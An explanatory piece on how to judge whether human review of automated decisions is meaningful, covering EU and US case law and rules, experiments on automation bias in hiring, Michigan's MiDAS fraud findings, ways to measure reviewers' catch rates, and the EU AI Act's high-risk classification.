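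In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked how the agency had arrived at the score, SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined the method but withheld the details as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions, but the court rejected this argument. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

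The judges worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had been treated as making a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from the agency, and the bank would not have known how the score was produced. An assessor can therefore conclude very little from the presence of a person at the end of the process. If loan officers refuse nearly everyone with a low agency score, the agency made the decision.

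Under the ruling, whether an agency's scoring falls under Article 22 depends on how its customers use the scores, which the agency may neither control nor know. The judges also set no figure for "strongly". A bank that follows a score in 99 per cent of refusals clearly meets the test, but it is unclear whether one that follows it in 70 per cent does.

### What the Uber cases add about proof

Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether Uber employees had played a real part in decisions to shut drivers in Britain and Portugal out of the company's app over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist team had examined the evidence. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal described the human part as little more than symbolic. The appeal judges expected Uber to prove that the team's work had made a difference, and Uber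 had not explained what qualifications the employees had or how much they knew.

The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar view of Uber's practices in 2026. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far. Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated accounts flagged for suspected fraud and permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had failed to tell drivers this. Uber is appealing the fine, which it calls disproportionate, and says that people are now involved in the decisions.

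The temporary blocks show why an assessor should ask whether human review comes before or after a decision takes effect. A driver cannot earn money through the app while blocked, so if a reviewer lifts the block after a week, the driver has still lost a week's income.

Hennis proposes that employers check whether a reviewer has the authority to reach a different outcome, sees why the system flagged the person, and has the time, training and standing to disagree. These checks are sensible, but Hennis also wants reviewers to disagree often enough to prove that they can. A manager could turn that into a quota, and reviewers would then reverse some correct decisions to meet it.

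Hennis also argues that the duty to involve a human stays with the organisation that decides about the person, whatever its contract with a supplier says. This duty was simple to assign in Uber's case, because Uber built the software and used it on its own drivers. After *SCHUFA*, the supplier of a score may also be making the decision, so an assessor may have to describe human involvement at both organisations.

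### Colorado presumes that a score mattered

Colorado set a lower threshold than "solely". Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the statutory definition, under which the tool's output must be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The EU AI Act has a separate test of material influence to decide which systems are exempt from its high-risk category.

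California's rules, which take effect on the same day, are closer to the European approach. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only if a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules, by contrast, can cover a tool that only guides or assists a human.

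An employer might respond that its recruiters see the scores but pay no attention to them. Colorado's attorney general dealt with this in rules he adopted on 19 November 2026. According to Staney, who quotes the adopted text, the rules presume that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making. The employer then has to rebut the presumption, and the rules list evidence that can help:

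- The decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had the expertise to understand the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no rebuttal.

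The department had consulted on two versions in August. The first focused on the order of events, so an employer could point to a judgement that the decision-maker had recorded before the output was available. The second focused on the quality of the review, including independent analysis, authority and subject knowledge. The evidence Staney lists mostly resembles the second version, but it also includes time.

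In an ordinary office, people often see scores and files on the same screen, so the quality of a review is easier to document than whether the reviewer reached a judgement before seeing the score. But it is weaker evidence of independence. A manager can spend twenty minutes on a candidate's work samples and still read them more harshly after seeing a score of 31. Even a conscientious reviewer can be affected by *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The score can't influence a judgement recorded before it appears, so an assessor should give that judgement more weight, even where the law doesn't require it.

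The August draft also extended the presumption to outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees, which would cover the 190 applicants whom the recruiter with the shortlist never considered. However, the statute excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. This boundary may be hard to apply, because a summary that omits an applicant's best reference can do as much damage as a low score, and one that describes her as a poor communicator contains a judgement. The draft would have counted such an opinion or characterisation as an inference, which can trigger the presumption.

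Colorado also lets rejected candidates ask for a human review. Staney reports that an employer has 30 days to explain the part a covered tool played in a rejection. If the candidate asks for a review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, and the reviewer may not use AI. The review is a real check on the decision, but it happens after the rejection has taken effect, when someone else may already have the job.

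The explanation could also help an outside assessor. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) requires an employer to describe the role of any human reviewers as well as the role of the tool. In the draft's example, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that it gave the automated score and the interviewers' scores equal weight. That is far more informative than "a human made the final decision", but it doesn't show whether the interviewers saw the automated score before they gave their own.

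Neither the law nor its rules are fully in force. Staney notes that the adopted rules are not yet final and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. A court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, so failing to rebut it does not mean an employer has discriminated.

### A human in the loop who decides nothing

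The bank officer's screen shows the applicant's name, the score and the cut-off of 600. She approves a refusal with one click, but to reverse it she has to write a justification and get her manager's signature. Over a year she approves 9,990 of the 10,000 refusals.

The loan officer is at level 5 on the ten-level scale, and the bank's organisation chart shows a human in the loop, but in practice the model refuses the loans. The officer doesn't see the payslips, has no time to ask for them and cannot reverse a refusal on her own authority. If the bank replaced her with a program that clicked "approve" 10,000 times, only ten applicants would get a different result.

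The bank would have trouble under all the legal tests. Its officer does not consider all the relevant data, as the European guidelines require, and the bank has nothing like the proof that the Amsterdam appeal judges wanted from Uber. In Colorado, it could not show an independent review of other substantial information. It would fail California's test on both the information the officer analyses and her authority to change the decision.

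The bank has two honest options. The first is to give officers the whole file, let them record a provisional decision before they see the score, and allow them to reverse refusals themselves. At fifteen minutes a file, this takes ten hours of work a day instead of two. The second is to keep to two hours a day, review only the eight refusals closest to the cut-off, and describe the other 32 as automated. Under the GDPR, the bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 for those 32, and applicants would need a working way to reach a person. Many banks would probably prefer the second option because it is cheaper. It gives most applicants less human attention than the old procedure promised, but about as much as they were getting.

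The bank cannot tell from the approval rate alone how well the officer reviews refusals. If the model had made only ten mistakes, an excellent reviewer would also approve the other 9,990 refusals. If 1,000 of the refusals were wrong, the log would look the same, but the officer would have caught at most ten of them, or 1 per cent.

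## Measuring whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

To learn how often its loan officer catches the model's errors, the bank has to count how many refusals were wrong and how many of those she reversed. An assessor can then work out how much harm remains after review.

Suppose a system handles N cases and gets a share e of them wrong, which makes N × e errors. If reviewers correct a share c of those errors in time, a share 1 − c gets through. Multiplying by s, the average harm that an uncorrected error does, gives the harm from missed errors:

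N × e × (1 − c) × s

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. The system is right in N × (1 − e) cases. If reviewers wrongly overturn a share w of these, at an average harm of t each, they add:

N × (1 − e) × w × t

The remaining harm comes from the errors reviewers miss plus the errors they introduce. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 5 per cent wrong, and reviewers catch 20 per cent of the errors. They correct 100 of the 500 errors and miss 400. If they also wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the 9,500 correct outputs, they add 95 errors, for a total of 495, only five fewer than with no review. If they wrongly overturn 2 per cent, the total is 590, and the review does more harm than good, assuming that both kinds of error are equally harmful.

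The reviewer's workload makes a catch rate of 20 per cent easy to believe. She reviews 400 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Each day's files contain about 20 wrong outputs, and she finds four of them. If she spent fifteen minutes on each file, as the loan officer would need to, she could review 32 a day, and the 10,000 cases would take her 313 working days.

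The formula needs a real quantity for s, such as euros or days without pay. Grades from "low" to "very high" are ordinal, so an assessor who has only grades should leave s out and report how many errors remain at each grade. Reporting by grade is also more informative, because an average doesn't show which errors the reviewers catch. Suppose 450 of the 500 errors cost someone €100 each and the other 50 cost €10,000 each, or €545,000 in all. Reviewers who catch 100 of the €100 errors have the same 20 per cent catch rate as reviewers who catch all 50 of the €10,000 errors and 50 of the €100 errors, but the first group leaves €535,000 of harm and the second leaves €40,000.

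It also helps to split the catch rate into the share of errors that reach a reviewer, the share of those she notices, and the share of those she corrects in time. If the three shares are 80, 50 and 50 per cent, the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. Letting the reviewer reverse decisions without a manager's signature might raise the last share to 100 per cent and double the catch rate without any improvement in her judgement.

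### Two experiments on biased hiring advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a hiring system that discriminates. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States who screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth plainly lacked the qualifications.

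The first round came without advice. In the other three, participants saw recommendations that the researchers had simulated, with no racial bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The moderate bias matched the preferences of real language models or reversed them. Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to favour one group by two to one, so the researchers measured how often white candidates were in the majority. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

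| Recommendations | How often the system favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Without the system's recommendations, participants treated the groups equally. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched that bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. Some participants shifted towards the recommendations even though they rated them as poor.

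Carelessness doesn't explain well why participants followed the biased advice. They picked the unqualified candidate, whom the system never recommended, in 345 of the 2,300 rounds (15 per cent), but Wilson and colleagues dropped those rounds from the analysis. The results therefore describe people who had read carefully enough to avoid an obviously unsuitable candidate and still followed the biased advice.

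The table does not show a catch rate of 10 per cent. The participants were members of the public, mostly with little or no hiring experience, and nothing depended on their choices. The four main candidates were equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, and following the recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. A recruiter who sees one shortlist also has little chance of knowing that the system always prefers the same group. The pattern appears only across many decisions, so finding it requires what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

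Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran the second experiment with professionals and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, as if hiring or lending to them. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

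Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both advised groups which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference to how often people took the advice, and they were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They chose the system's preferred applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, even when it graded that applicant clearly higher. But they did not correct the advice where it was unfair. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair system showed no such preference, while those advised by the discriminatory system tended to choose against women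 and Italians. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in a summary that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

The Americans followed the system closely, while Gaudeul and colleagues saw no automation bias in the Europeans and described them as averse to algorithms. The designs probably explain much of this difference, because the Europeans had money at stake, saw applicants who differed in age, income and education, and had just written down their own preferences. In both experiments, though, the system's bias carried over into the human decisions. An assessor who hears that recruiters "often disagree with the tool" therefore learns very little about whether they disagree when it is wrong.

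### Michigan's fraud findings

The best-known figures from outside the laboratory come from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's unemployment agency introduced in 2013. It searched benefit claims for fraud, making some findings by itself and referring other claims to an investigator.

Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that the state charged claimants a penalty of 400 per cent of the supposed fraud and could take it directly from their wages and tax refunds. Some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them in January 2024.

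The state later went back over the fraud penalties from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

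Other published figures come from earlier, partial reviews. The Associated Press (2017) reported a 93 per cent error rate for computer-only cases. This is consistent with Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), which reports that 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases were not fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim error rate of 47.5 per cent, or 6,872 of 14,454, for cases that involved staff.

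The difference between the 85 and 44 per cent error rates may reflect which claims investigators received rather than how many errors they caught, because nobody assigned the claims at random. The computer sent some claims to investigators and handled the rest itself. If it sent those with the strongest evidence of fraud, the error rate among them would have been lower even if the investigators had approved everything.

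A bigger problem for calculating a catch rate is that the review covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out claimants whom investigators had cleared. Investigators missed about 9,900 wrong findings (44 per cent of 22,589). The published figures are consistent with a catch rate of about 9 per cent, if investigators also cleared 1,000 innocent people, or about 80 per cent, if they cleared 40,000.

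Findings were also reversed for reasons other than a reviewer missing an error. In the interim review of cases with staff involvement, 72 per cent of the reversals came from a single practice. The agency had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March seemed to have done both at once. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who followed the agency's rule would have confirmed the finding, however carefully she read the file. Another 15 per cent of the reversals rested on information the agency obtained from claimants only later. The state says that in most of the reversals in the final review, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

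The figures do support the narrower conclusion that sending cases to investigators did not prevent thousands of fraud findings that the state later withdrew. At least some of the fault lay in the rule the investigators applied, and more of the same review could not have fixed that.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of *commission* when she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by rejecting a low-scoring borrower whose payslips show a good income. She makes an error of *omission* when she fails to act because the system gave no warning, for example by letting a forged payslip through.

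Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that when a system is usually right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work, so the bias is not simply laziness. A reviewer who has found no errors in 500 files has good reason to expect none in the next. If nothing bad happens for a while, reviewers may slip into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Training helps somewhat, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor explicit instructions to check eliminate the bias.

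Seeing the score first makes the problem worse because it anchors the reviewer's judgment. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant notices the facts that fit it more readily than those that don't. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which making people decide before they saw the advice reduced overreliance, although they liked and trusted such designs less. An employer that requires this should expect complaints and check that reviewers aren't entering a token first answer to get to the score.

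Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a reviewer gathers clues until she has enough to justify stepping in. A manager can raise the catch rate by telling reviewers to step in on weaker evidence, but they will then also overturn more correct outputs, so an assessor needs to measure both rates together. To catch more errors without overturning more correct outputs, reviewers need better information or more skill.

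Bias is only one reason why oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none, and neither does a form that nobody reads.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the case, the system and her own options to see when to step in and how.
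- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. Someone with a grudge against certain applicants, or a bonus for speed, may not.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the first three conditions together. If they are right, an employer cannot fairly blame a reviewer who had no access to the payslips, because the lack of access that made her ineffective also excuses her. *Don't blame me* (2026) found a similar pattern in how people see their own role. In an experiment about a drone crash, overseers without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the outcome than those who had one.

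A reviewer's good intentions can give way to other duties. In Sterz and colleagues' example, a personnel manager has to watch for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people with lower scores. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Accountability can also backfire if reviewers have to file a report after every override but not after an approval. A reviewer may then let a wrong output stand because she cannot easily explain her doubts.

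The four conditions are more useful for explaining a catch rate than for predicting one. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient knowledge" vague and do not say how much effectiveness is enough. A reviewer can satisfy all four conditions reasonably well and still miss half the errors. But the assessor can skip the test when a condition is clearly absent, as when reviewers have no way to change an output and the catch rate is therefore zero.

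### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

The scholar Ben Green thinks the problem lies in oversight policies as well as individual reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policy documents and found that they restrict fully automated decisions, stress human discretion or demand "meaningful" human input. He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People are bad at judging which outputs to trust, and explanations can make them trust wrong outputs more.

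He concludes from this that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it makes matters worse in two ways. It lets an agency adopt a system it would otherwise have had to fix or reject, because a human is supposedly there to catch the errors. It also shifts the blame from the leaders who bought the system to the employee who approved its output.

One of Green's cases is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false match from facial recognition software. The software companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system are more responsible than the detective.

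In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. He adds that judges may not notice when a score has influenced them, so their assurances that it didn't are weak evidence.

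He would require the agency to show, before adopting a system, that the use is acceptable and that people can oversee the system in practice. The agency would test the oversight arrangement with members of the public, then with practitioners, and submit the results for public approval. It would keep monitoring the reviewers after adoption.

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-protection hotline. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied call workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Some of the displayed scores had been miscalculated, and the researchers could compare them with the correct ones. The workers were more likely to go against a score when it was badly wrong. They also sent around 30 per cent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores for investigation. Unlike the loan officer who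 sees only a score, the workers could also base their judgement on the call they had heard and the family's records. Green acknowledges the study but thinks the rest of the evidence outweighs it.

Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Ana Maria Corrêa's *Better together* (2025) identifies accountability as one of them, since oversight makes a particular person responsible. A rejected applicant may reasonably want someone to answer for the decision, even if that person catches few errors. This reply works only if the person had some real control over the decision. Otherwise, oversight shifts blame in the way Green criticizes.

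Better design could also fix some forms of review. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known probability. The system acts if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting people choose any answer.

Green is persuasive about the burden of proof. The hotline study shows that oversight can work, but it is no reason to assume that it works at a particular bank. An assessor who follows Green would give no credit for a human reviewer until someone had tested that reviewer. Green also points out that even perfect reviewers would only make a system do its job accurately, and some jobs, such as predictive policing according to its critics, may be unjust even when done accurately. Testing reviewers can't settle whether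 a job is unjust, because that question is about the system's purpose.

### When review makes a good system worse

Green accepts that too much human involvement can make decisions worse. He thinks governments should rely mainly on an algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. He also cites several US jurisdictions where judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial and kept them in jail. Judges there have also often been harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same risk score. These interventions added errors and made the treatment of defendants less equal.

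The European hiring experiment supports the same conclusion. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more if they had followed either system every time. Because they overruled their system so often, they earned no more than colleagues who had no system. Two details weaken this result. The researchers built the systems from the performance of the same pool of applicants that the professionals chose from, without a separate test set, so the systems probably looked better than they would with new applicants. Earnings also measured only how well the chosen people performed, so a professional who gave up money to avoid following a sexist recommendation counts as a failure.

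The arithmetic supports the objection more firmly. Suppose a new model in the invented example gets only 0.5 per cent of its 10,000 cases wrong, or 50 instead of 500. The reviewers still catch 20 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the correct outputs. They now correct 10 errors and add about 100, which leaves about 140 errors instead of 50. Their review slightly reduced the number of errors under the old model, but now increases it because the new model makes fewer errors for them to catch.

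A reliable system may still need review, because the two kinds of error may do very different amounts of harm. On a line that makes brake bolts, an inspector who scraps a hundred sound bolts for each cracked one she finds is probably worth her salary. The balance is closer for loans, since overturning a correct refusal may leave someone with a debt she cannot repay. A low overall error rate can also hide a high one in a small group, and reviewers might do a lot of good by concentrating on that group. But the objection does show that we can't assume human review is harmless, and an assessor who reports c without w leaves out the harm that review does to real people.

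### Testing a live arrangement

Some of these quantities are easy to obtain and others take months of work. The easiest is **time per case**, which most systems already log. The assessor should look at the spread as well as the average, because an average of three minutes can come from a few long reviews and hundreds of five-second clicks. If reading a file takes at least ten minutes and the reviewer closed nine out of ten files within one minute, she didn't read them. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she reviewed the file properly, because she may have left it open during lunch or spent twenty minutes finding reasons to agree with the score.

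*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that logging reviewers' activity is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to evaluate performance. Reviewers who know that managers track their review time will learn to log the expected amount.

**Override rates** take almost as little effort to collect and, as with the loan officer's 9,990 approvals, are easy to misread. Charette gives the example of an automated system that rated the disabilities of US military veterans. Staff overrode only 2 per cent of its 1.4 million ratings, although it awarded considerably more than human raters would have. The low override rate is alarming only because there was separate evidence that the ratings were too high.

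Comparing override rates is more informative than looking at one rate alone. If a bank assigns files to its officers at random, and one officer overrides the system on 0.1 per cent of them while another does so on 5 per cent, at least one of them is wrong about when to step in, though the comparison doesn't show which. A rate that falls every afternoon suggests fatigue. Green recommends checking overrides for racial disparities, which would show whether reviewers are more generous to some applicants than to others with the same score.

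**Seeded errors** measure the catch rate directly. The bank slips files with known mistakes into the reviewer's normal work and counts how many she corrects. One file might show an invented applicant whose income the system has recorded as €1,400 instead of €4,100. Someone has to make sure the seeded files never lead to a real decision. The hotline's miscalculated scores were an accidental version of this test on real families.

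Using more seeded errors gives a more precise estimate of how many a reviewer catches. If she catches 10 out of 50, the measured rate is 20 per cent, but chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent. With 40 out of 200, the range narrows to between 15 and 26 per cent. The seeded errors also have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer may catch every misplaced decimal point but never notice that the model gives lower scores to people from one district. She may also be more alert if she knows about the test, or if seeding makes errors much more common than usual. A seeded test will therefore usually overstate how well reviewers catch real errors, which makes a poor result more conclusive than a good one.

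Seeded errors don't show how often reviewers overturn outputs that were right. For that the bank needs a **blind second review**, in which another qualified person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include cases that the first reviewer approved. Here is an invented result for 1,000 cases, taking the second reviewer's judgement as correct:

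| | Output was right | Output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer let it stand | 931 | 40 |
| First reviewer overturned it | 19 | 10 |

The first reviewer caught only 10 of the 50 errors and overturned 19 outputs that were right, so her review raised the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 59. Her override rate might still look healthy, at 29 outputs or 2.9 per cent.

The second reviewer can make mistakes too, and when the system's errors are rare, even a few mistakes distort the results. If she misjudges 3 per cent of cases, about 77 outputs will look wrong instead of 50, and over a third of those will be her own mistakes. Having two people review the sample independently and discuss their disagreements reduces this problem, though it doubles the cost. It doesn't help when everyone applies the same bad rule. A second investigator in Michigan who averaged quarterly wages would have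 agreed with the first, and oversight would have looked excellent. The assessor can guard against this by choosing a second reviewer from outside the organisation or by checking the outcomes of appeals.

These results go out of date. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing a system weakens the skills that oversight requires, so a reviewer who used to assess loans herself may catch fewer errors after two years of checking a machine's work. A new version of the model may make fewer mistakes, or kinds of mistakes she has never seen. The bank should repeat the seeded test and the second review after any model update, and whenever it changes the reviewers' workload or what they see on the screen.

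## How the EU AI Act classifies by purpose and then requires oversight

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system by what it is for, and then requires human oversight only if the system is high-risk. The provider has to determine the class before selling the system or putting it into service, when nobody has yet reviewed its output. The quality of human oversight therefore doesn't change the class. For example, a bank's credit model would stay in the same class even if tests showed that loan officers caught 95 per cent of its errors.

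The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are the most detailed guide to the classification. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described them as a draft at the end of July, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The Commission acknowledges that even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft's examples are good evidence of how regulators will read the law, but a court could still disagree with them.

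### The order of the test

Only an AI system can be high-risk. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A single line of code that refuses everyone from certain postcodes probably falls outside this definition, even though it may do as much harm as a model. For software that meets the definition, an assessor asks four questions in order:

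1. Does Article 5 ban the use?
2. Is the system a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety check?
3. Is its intended purpose on the list in Annex III?
4. If it is on the list, does an exemption in Article 6(3) apply?

The bans come first because nobody needs to classify a system that is illegal to sell or use. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Human review rarely makes a banned use lawful. For example, an employer can't run emotion recognition on its staff even if a manager checks every reading. The ban on predicting who will commit a crime is a partial exception, since it allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts. Systems exempt from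 a ban are usually classified as high-risk, including workplace emotion recognition with a medical or safety purpose.

The product route covers AI systems that are products regulated by certain EU safety laws, or safety components of such products. These systems are high-risk if the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements. The Commission's overview cites AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's briefing, called the draft guidelines' interpretation of this test expansive and predicted that it would make substantially more systems high-risk. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, excluded products that need the outside check only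 for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. It also moved machinery to a separate regime.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed under each area are high-risk. For example, the list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not assessing a company from its balance sheet. Data protection law or national law may still forbid a listed use.

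### Why a human reviewer does not lower the class

For Annex III, the European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is high-risk. Human review of a credit model's refusals doesn't change the model's purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by writing a human reviewer into the instructions. The model is high-risk whether a bank's officer approves 9,990 of 10,000 refusals with one click or its officers spend fifteen minutes on every file.

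Human involvement can still help show what task a system performs. Consider an official who decides claims for public benefits. If her software only retrieves the relevant legal provisions, her own evaluation of every claim helps show that the software does preparatory work, and its provider may be able to exempt it. If the software recommends refusing a claim, it is evaluating the claim too, so her involvement no longer supports an exemption, even if her powers and time are unchanged.

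### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system whose purpose is on the Annex III list if the system meets one of four conditions. Systems that are high-risk under the product route can't be exempted this way. Most of the examples below come from the draft guidelines, and the last two in the right-hand column apply the Commission's rules to its own examples.

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
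|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | A tool converts visa documents into text and files them in fixed folders | The tool also labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | A tool flags contradictions in a finished decision | A tool checks a decision and offers a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | A tool looks for inconsistencies in completed benefit checks, for quality control | The tool infers criteria from past checks and proposes a new assessment |
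| Preparatory task | A tool gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | The tool recommends a result for a particular claimant |

Sorting is procedural when the categories involve no judgement, such as the school year a child is applying for. It is no longer procedural when the tool ranks the material by value, because an official may never open the "less useful" pile. Procedural work can happen during the assessment, but a preparatory task has to come before it.

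A tool that improves finished work may change the wording or clarity of a decision, but not anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. A tool that rewrites a refusal letter in plainer language would probably qualify, unless it also added a new ground for the refusal.

The condition on past decisions gives software the most latitude, because the software's comparison may lead an official to change a decision she has already made. The Act requires proper human review first, which the Commission interprets as a meaningful and comprehensive look at everything that went into the original assessment. Because this review is part of the legal test, the Commission's general statement that human involvement does not affect classification is slightly too strong. The provider also has to promise review that it cannot deliver itself, since its customers decide how much time their reviewers get.

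The four conditions all concern *material influence*. A system has none if it does not affect the substance of a decision, and thereby its outcome. The Commission judges this mainly by the type of output. General information can count as preparation, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case "plays a decisive role" in the decision.

The Commission's draft leaves a provider almost no room to argue that a good official can ignore a recommendation. Colorado's rules leave more, since an employer there can rebut the presumption of material influence with evidence of an independent review. The experiments on hiring advice give some support to the Commission's approach, because the system's bias affected the choices of even those professionals who often rejected its advice. A provider that classifies a product before its first sale would also have no evidence about reviewers.

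A provider needs to meet only one condition and doesn't have to prove separately that its system is harmless. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain but says regulators should interpret the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

### Profiling rules out an exemption

A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or economic situation. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them. A customs tool that uses routes, container numbers and payment methods to find suspicious shipments doesn't profile anyone, because it evaluates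 the goods.

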